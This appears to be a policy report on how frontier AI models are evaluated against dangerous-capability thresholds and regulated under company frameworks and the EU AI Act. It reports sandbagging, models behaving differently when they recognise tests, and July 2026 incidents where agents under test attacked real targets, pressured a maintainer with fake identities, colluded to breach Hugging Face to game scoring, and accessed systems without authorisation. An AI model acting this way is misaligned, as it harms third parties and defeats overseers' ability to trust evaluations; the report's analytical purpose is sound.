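The review covers academic benchmarks, and some government tests do better. AISI and CAISI publish margins of error for many of their results, and capture-the-flag tasks have a clear outcome. Even so, a test may be very good evidence of whether a model can find flaws in a particular program but weak evidence of whether it could attack a hospital.

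The usual remedy is a more realistic test, such as a simulated network or a laboratory trial. But realistic tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators can run fewer of them, and fewer tasks give a less precise score.

### How SWE-Bench Verified wore out

Even a valid benchmark stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top. For example, OpenAI published SWE-Bench Verified in August 2024, after human reviewers had removed faulty tasks from an older set. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved about 33% of the tasks. By February 2026 the best models solved about 81%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

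Part of the reason was that the remaining failures were a poor measure of the models' ability. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed, and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. A flawless programmer who had not seen the answers might therefore score not much above 84%, so a model at 81% was already close to the practical limit. Any further gains could easily have come from leaked answers.

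CAISI's 2026 results show the effect. Four models that scored within seven points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified were spread over 36 points on the private PortBench. An official who saw only the older benchmark's scores would have thought the models were about equally good at programming.

Evaluators have to quickly replace tests that have become too easy. In spring 2026, models completed AISI's two cyber ranges for the first time within weeks of each other. Scores on a new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so each replacement also interrupts the record of progress. Evaluators can restore the comparison by running older models on the new test, if those models are still available.

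### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation is the best-measured reason for a low score. AISI's time-horizon estimate for cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 with a larger token budget, and AISI now tests at several budgets.

Faulty tasks can also lower scores, as the broken tests in SWE-Bench Verified did. Evaluators may mistake the resulting failures for limits of the model, and the mistake is easy to miss because models are expected to fail hard tasks. In July 2026, AISI found that it had misconfigured the instructions in some runs of a cyber test, which made the task appear to have no permitted solution. It now does additional checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution.

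Refusals can have a large effect too. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests that AISI published in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs on a containment test. AISI excluded the refusals, and the model succeeded in 45% of its remaining attempts on the least protected version of the test. If refusals were equally common in that version and AISI had counted them as failures, the success rate would have been only about 16%. Evaluators who want to measure the model's underlying ability can exclude refusals, as AISI did, or ask the developer for a version that refuses less.

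A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI said in its December 2025 trends report that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that there was not yet evidence of any doing it spontaneously. The report predates the 2026 models, so it is weak reassurance about them.

In the same month, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting models that underperform. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Further training worked better for recovering the hidden ability. The underperforming models reached their full level after training on a single correct demonstration of the task.

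The same training sometimes also improved honest models, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This hardly matters for a safety test, because evaluators want to know the most a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier failure. Access is a greater problem, because an evaluator who can only send prompts to a model would need the developer's help to train it.

### Models that recognise a test

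Models often recognise that they are being tested, and the newest ones do so more often. According to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Alignment evaluations examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it found that in 43% of its audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence what it did. The two figures are compatible, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing what it does. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate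 of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, since the rate of recognition alone isn't enough to correct a score.

The few experiments on how models behave when they know they are being tested give mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions, so some models may have done badly because they had guessed the purpose wrongly.

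A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models found a stronger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose the change that looked most revealing, and calls the results very tentative. Still, such a large difference between two closely related models suggests that evaluators can't assume the next model will react to a test as the last one did.

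Recognising a test affects capability scores less, because knowing that a task is a test doesn't give a model the ability to do it. If Mythos 5.2 takes over a simulated network by the intended route, it has the necessary skills, whatever it believed about the network. Capture-the-flag tasks are obviously exercises anyway. The exception is when a model recognises a particular published benchmark and remembers the answers, which is another case of contamination.

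Low scores are more open to doubt. A model that knows it is being tested for dangerous abilities could have a reason to do badly, and the 96% figure means evaluators can no longer count on the model not noticing. That figure doesn't show that the model held back. One surprisingly poor result doesn't show it either, because newer models often do worse than older ones on some tasks. A pattern would be more convincing, such as failing easy questions about weapons while answering harder questions on harmless subjects.

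A model may also be more willing to act when it recognises a test. For example, it may attack a company that appears to be simulated but refuse to attack a real one. This helps evaluators who want to find the upper limit of the model's ability, but it makes their results a poor predictor of how the model will behave with customers.

### Tests that reached the real world

In two incidents in July 2026, agents under evaluation acted against real targets. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers a cyber task that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the open internet that were outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence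 of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do with an attacker's resources. It acknowledged that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered it soon enough as models improved.

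Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a safe environment for AISI and found that the model's arguments for this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

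In the other July incident, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to game the evaluation by finding out how it was scored. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that the break-in had renewed scrutiny of how developers and governments test models.

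Mistakes in the set-up can have similar results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation partner's environment was connected. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only later, because the first scan had left out some transcripts from tests with internet access.

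AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The limits make a repeat less likely, but they also remove some tools a real attacker would have, so models may score somewhat lower in AISI's future tests.

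## How is a threshold for dangerous capability set and judged to be crossed?

Tests produce scores, but companies write most of their thresholds in words. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, evaluators must judge whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. They may know that the model answered 52 of 100 questions about laboratory work correctly, but no formula converts that score into a judgment about the threshold. Relying on the score alone can lead to a badly wrong judgment. In the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025, novices gained little from models that had outscored experts on biology questions.

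A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which extra precautions are meant to begin. Companies usually set these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Most of the frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain such thresholds.

### From a harm to a warning level

A company starts by choosing the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such a harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be new, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to undo. It dropped political persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because persuasion did not fit this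 definition. Google DeepMind still has what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, so companies can disagree about which capabilities need a threshold even before testing begins.

The company then works back from the harm to the capabilities it requires. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, staff analyse the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and set the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm.

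They also need a baseline against which to measure help. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for its novel weapons threshold, is the best AI models of 2023. If companies compared each model only with the one before, ten models in a row could each add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold, even though the total gain was large. A fixed baseline prevents this. The British and American institutes instead compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models already on the market in 2024. That comparison measured what one release added, while the frameworks' thresholds depend on how much AI as a whole has helped a novice.

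OpenAI then uses tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. For biological weapons, these tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. If these leave doubt, its advisers can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, probing by human experts or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

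A company examines a model more closely when its score reaches a warning level. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which leave a safety buffer because a model may improve before its next full assessment. For example, if a score of 80 would mean danger and scores can rise by 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold has to be 65.

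It is hard to know how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that by October 2024 its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The current policy names no tests in advance because Anthropic thinks it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

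Fixing a number in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. But tests saturate quickly, and a pass mark chosen two years ago may now mean very little. As a compromise, OpenAI sets a number but treats it as one input to a "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if its staff conclude the model is still far from the dangerous level. That is reasonable when the first alert was too sensitive, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a threshold or making an excuse.

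### What the three frameworks require

Two of the three frameworks changed in 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April, and the latest version Anthropic listed on 2 December was 3.4, from July (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting that version, but OpenAI was still using its definition of the highest cyber threshold that month.

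| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Help with new weapons | Can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a weapon without human intervention | No separate level |
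| Cyber attacks | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Evidence | Internal and outside evaluations, with no tests fixed in advance | Automated tests with preset levels, then deep dives if needed | "Early warning evaluations", expert assessments and other information |
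| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic and OpenAI word their biological weapons thresholds similarly, but Google DeepMind's includes expected harm. To apply it, the company has to estimate what the model can do, how many people might misuse it and how much damage they would do. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would cause "significant but not severe harm".

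Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Few of these specialists would take part in a trial, so evaluators will find this threshold even harder to test than one about novices.

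The cyber thresholds differ most. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, calls OpenAI's High level vague and objects that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording allows for that case, because it lists automation as only one way of removing bottlenecks. But whether a model that made a criminal gang five times as productive would count as High depends on how OpenAI's leaders interpret the wording. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber attacks. The company does restrict models because of their cyber abilities, as it did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it has not published a threshold that outsiders could use to check such decisions.

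Companies also differ in what they require after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and staff must halt further development until they have specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind allows a public release once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For its main thresholds, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough.

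According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. One objection is that a promise that depends on rivals gives the least protection when competition is fiercest. Anthropic replies that it remains free to pause and will publicly grade itself against its own safety goals.

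The other two companies also take their rivals into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its own protections stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models already offer the same ability with weaker protections. Under all three policies, two models with identical test results could face different restrictions a year apart because of what other companies did in between.

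Company executives make the final judgement at OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind doesn't say publicly who does. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, welcomes the new lower levels but calls the governance section thin and the outside accountability limited. OpenAI's board has a committee that oversees the leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, see each risk report after the executives have approved it. The board and the Trust need to give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

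### Ruling a capability out

Evaluators can try to rule a capability in, by showing that the model has it, or rule it out, by showing that the model would lack it even if someone else got more out of the model than they did. A wide range of test results does neither, and many of the most important decisions since 2025 have concerned models in that range.

Suppose a company tests its models on 100 questions about solving laboratory problems, on which specialists average 60. It has decided that a model as good as the specialists might give a novice serious help. Its new model scores 52, but a determined user might raise that score by finding better prompts and tools or paying for more computing time. The evaluators allow 10 points for this. The model could then reach 62, above the specialists' average, so they can't rule the capability out.

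| Measured score | Score with the allowance | What the evaluators can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | The model is below the expert level, even with better elicitation |
| 52 | 62 | The model may reach the expert level, so they cannot rule the capability out |
| 65 | 75 | The model has reached the expert level on this test |

A score of 65 would be a good reason to take precautions, but it would not prove that the model could help a novice make a weapon, because the questions test that ability only indirectly.

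Chance adds more doubt. With 100 questions and a score of 52%, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so another set of equally hard questions could easily have given 47 or 57. To be about 95% sure of not underestimating the model, evaluators would add 1.64 standard errors, or roughly 8 points, and arrive at 70. Under that stricter criterion, they could rule out the capability only for models that scored below about 42.

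They could also try harder to get a good performance from the model. Suppose they spend two more weeks on prompts and tools, the score rises to 56, and they now believe that a skilled user could gain only another 3 points. The upper estimate falls from 62 to 59 before any allowance for chance, so the evaluators have a stronger case for ruling the capability out even though the score rose. The allowance for further gains is the weak point, because nobody observes the performance that a better set-up would have produced, and a company in a hurry could pick a small number. OpenAI says that it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but only seven of the policies in METR's comparison covered elicitation.

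Whether 52 should lead to precautions also depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. After a false alarm, unnecessary filters block legitimate biologists, the release is delayed and monitoring uses computing power. A miss means the developer releases a dangerous model without enough protection, and it cannot take the model back if it has let people download it.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the model really has the dangerous ability. Leaving aside the cost of precautions that turn out to be necessary, and assuming that they work, precautions are worthwhile when

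p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that missing a dangerous capability would be 50 times as bad as adding filters needlessly. The company should then add filters once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the precaution is instead to halt development, and halting needlessly is ten times as bad as adding filters needlessly, the probability has to exceed 10/60, or about 17%. It therefore makes sense to add filters on fairly weak evidence and to require stronger evidence before stopping a training programme.

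A developer that considers only its own losses will wait for a higher probability of danger than the public would want before declaring the threshold crossed, because it bears most of the losses from a false alarm, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. Legal liability and the fear of scandal reduce this difference but probably don't remove it, which is a good argument for letting someone outside the company judge. However, an evaluator who lost nothing from false alarms might never rule out a dangerous capability. Every new model would then be "potentially dangerous", and the threshold would no longer help anyone decide which models need the most protection.

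### Precautionary classifications

Anthropic made the best-known precautionary decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included classifiers (separate AI models that check requests and answers) and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that its earlier models had crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer do this for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed it.

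Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could be released in two ways. It could be far enough below the threshold to need only the ordinary protections, or it could be above the threshold and have the ASL-3 protections, with a follow-up assessment to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. Opus 4 had not clearly qualified for the first route, so Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections. This was cautious, but eight days before the release Anthropic had made the ASL-3 standard slightly easier to meet by no longer requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

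OpenAI has handled its High level in much the same way. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. On one capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In response, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again because it couldn't rule that level out.

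That response to the capture-the-flag scores was sensible, even though the exercise has no defenders and the High threshold refers to hardened targets. A rise of 49 points in three months is a good reason to prepare early, though not good evidence that the next model can break into a well-run network. The "High" label therefore covers both models that OpenAI believes have the ability and models it lacks the evidence to rule out. An official who cites the label as proof of what a model can do may be claiming more than OpenAI did.

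The first Critical classification began with the same kind of doubt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It tightened its security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new controls. Constantin put the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.

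On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement had left the matter in doubt, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had led the company to conclude that the model met the Critical threshold. Irregular's mixed results in the same month give that finding some support but leave room for argument, because the Critical definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems. What counts as "many" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

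The framework's instruction to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level was harder to follow exactly. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document when Astra did, and it paused only some of the work on the model. Leaving the most important safeguards to be written later depends on the company having enough warning to write them in time.

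Doubt doesn't always lead a company to apply the higher classification. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It kept the lower classification but, because of this doubt, published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the higher classification would have called for in some form. Taking the precaution without changing the classification makes it easier for readers to see what the company believes.

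### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research raises a different problem because it concerns the speed of progress across many models. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and the automation of research is probably one of the reasons.

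Anthropic considers acceleration dramatic when it observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective increase is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which requires a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic added this explanation in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also mean doubling its researchers' productivity.

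On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it was uncertain but did not think the model met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

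Zinner also gives the best reason for acting on expectation, which is that benchmark results show faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished. A company that waits for those results will therefore decide too late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Evidence that outsiders have examined shows that the earlier judgement was close. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean about a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No current measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although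 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Outsiders can't check an expectation without the forecasts behind it. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help other developers, and its filing doesn't identify the future models or how much acceleration the company expects. The determination is unlikely to be self-serving exaggeration, since it creates more work for Anthropic and could alarm investors. But another company could just as easily use an expectation to reach the opposite conclusion, and outsiders couldn't check that either.

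The threshold comes with plans for closer logging of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic checks on how Claude behaves. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic says its newest released model hasn't crossed it, so the November determination may not yet have triggered this requirement.

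Other companies define the same danger in ways that rely less on forecasts. Google DeepMind's first level requires that AI "has been used" to accelerate development, with progress substantially faster than in the past. OpenAI's Critical level can be met either by a superhuman AI researcher, as an early sign, or by a measured speedup in which a new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold speedup is much easier to recognise than a twofold one, but by the time OpenAI had observed it for several months, it would have several generations of models to deal with.

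### Capability, computing power or estimated risk

The three companies base their thresholds mainly on capability. The advantages are that capability is close to what people worry about and that evaluators can test it, at least indirectly, before anyone is hurt. The main objections are that the wording is vague, test results depend on elicitation, and capability alone doesn't determine harm. Developers can answer the last objection by assessing safeguards separately once a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Better tests can reduce the first two problems, but someone will still have to decide what "significantly" means.

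A threshold could instead depend on the amount of computing used to train the model. A developer knows this amount before training begins, and it isn't affected by prompts or by the model refusing questions. European rules use such a number to determine which models face extra duties.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, however, and it gets worse with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Users can also raise a model's performance after training by giving it a larger token budget.

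Supporters can reply that the threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. Used that way, it spares small developers the cost of a full evaluation. Regulators would still have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring in more models that are harmless.

The most direct approach is to set a limit on risk itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The model then adds 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten of these would reduce this to one every hundred years. A government could compare such figures with the risks it accepts from nuclear power stations or chemical plants, and good safeguards would count in a developer's favour.

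The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. If the figures for the number of attempts and the effect of the model could each be three times too high or too low, the estimated risk before safeguards ranges from almost one attack a year to one in 90 years. Critics can fairly say that a company could get whatever result it liked. But a capability threshold depends on the same guesses, since whoever decided that help for a novice was dangerous enough to require filters must have had some idea of how many novices might try. An explicit estimate at least lets others dispute the individual numbers.

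In practice, the frameworks combine these approaches. Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release and the record of past misuse before it accepts the remaining risk, and it concedes that this often involves "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months that cover its models' abilities and protections together. For now, this mixture seems better than any single measure. Computing power can help show which models to test, test results can show when precautions are due, and even a rough estimate of risk is useful for deciding how strong they should be.

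### The part government results play

Government evaluators supply evidence for company decisions, but none of the three frameworks gives them a vote or a veto. Anthropic includes outside evaluations among the evidence for its risk reports "as appropriate". OpenAI says it will seek independent tests when a release warrants deeper testing and such tests are "available and feasible". Google DeepMind may consult governments and aims to inform them if a model that has reached one of its main thresholds poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

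OpenAI made its first judgement about Astra before any government testing that it has described. In its 7 August announcement, the company based the decision on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and promised that government agencies would test the model later. OpenAI has not shown that a government result caused the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets", though one may have contributed, since the company gathered more evidence between the two judgements.

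Even when a government result is public, it rarely matches the wording of a company's threshold. AISI typically concludes that a model could attack small, weakly defended networks. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so its executives have to decide how far AISI's finding shows that a model has reached that level. AISI's newer, better-protected range is closer to that description, but it still has no active defenders. A company could cite the same result as evidence for or against rating a model High.

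Governments can contribute most where companies lack the necessary knowledge. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and its framework calls for consulting the US government on any response to models with such abilities. A government evaluator also doesn't lose sales when a test delays a product, so it can weigh the harm from missing a dangerous capability more as the public would. The US government has set its own classified threshold for cyber capability, so it and a company can reach different conclusions about the same model.

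## What do laws in Europe and the United States require?

No European or American law sets a benchmark score above which a developer may not release a model. The main laws on frontier models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under all three, developers test their own models and largely choose their own thresholds. Unlike voluntary safety frameworks, these laws legally require developers to report the results and penalize those that fail to. Only the European law lets a government test a model without the developer's agreement or order it off the market.

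### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which is roughly its term for frontier models. Under *Article 51*, a model enters this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", assessed with technical tools that include "indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

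In practice, Article 51 of the EU AI Act relies mainly on computing power to identify models with high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), though a developer can try to rebut this. As of July 2026, the text named no benchmark or pass mark.

The lawmakers meant the computing figure to be a starting point. According to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, it should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks that strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks. The European Commission can add benchmarks through secondary legislation.

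A study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a way to do this. It takes models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks and applies principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain most of the differences between models. Regulators could use the resulting measure to identify models with high-impact capabilities. Like CAISI's single number for ability, this measure has the weakness that it depends on which benchmarks are included.

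A legal cut-off would also give developers with models near it a reason to want low scores, whereas they normally want high ones. Weak elicitation would help them get low scores, so regulators would need to check how hard they had tried to draw out each model's capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold. Annex XIII, as reproduced by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, lists seven criteria for this. One is the model's results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. Others include its size, training data and number of users. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has a lot of discretion in deciding whether to designate a small model with alarming results on cyber evaluations.

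### Who has to test, and when the Commission can

Under *Article 55*, developers of these models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other attacks. *Recital 114* calls for evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market, and allows internal or independent testing.

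Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office run its own evaluation of a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Article 92 does not establish routine testing before every release.

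The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the tests, which helps keep private questions secret. The British and American testing centres have no comparable legal rights.

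The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude experts with such contracts, but the requirement could complicate appointments because many organisations with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with developers.

The same regulation comes closest of any of these laws to granting a power to block a release. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A high score on a dangerous capability test would therefore not be enough by itself, although releasing such a model without adequate protections could break the Act.

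### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogues are not sufficient. Limited capacity may also make the office cautious. Its evaluation unit, described in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), is much smaller than AISI's technical staff of more than 100.

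The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies.

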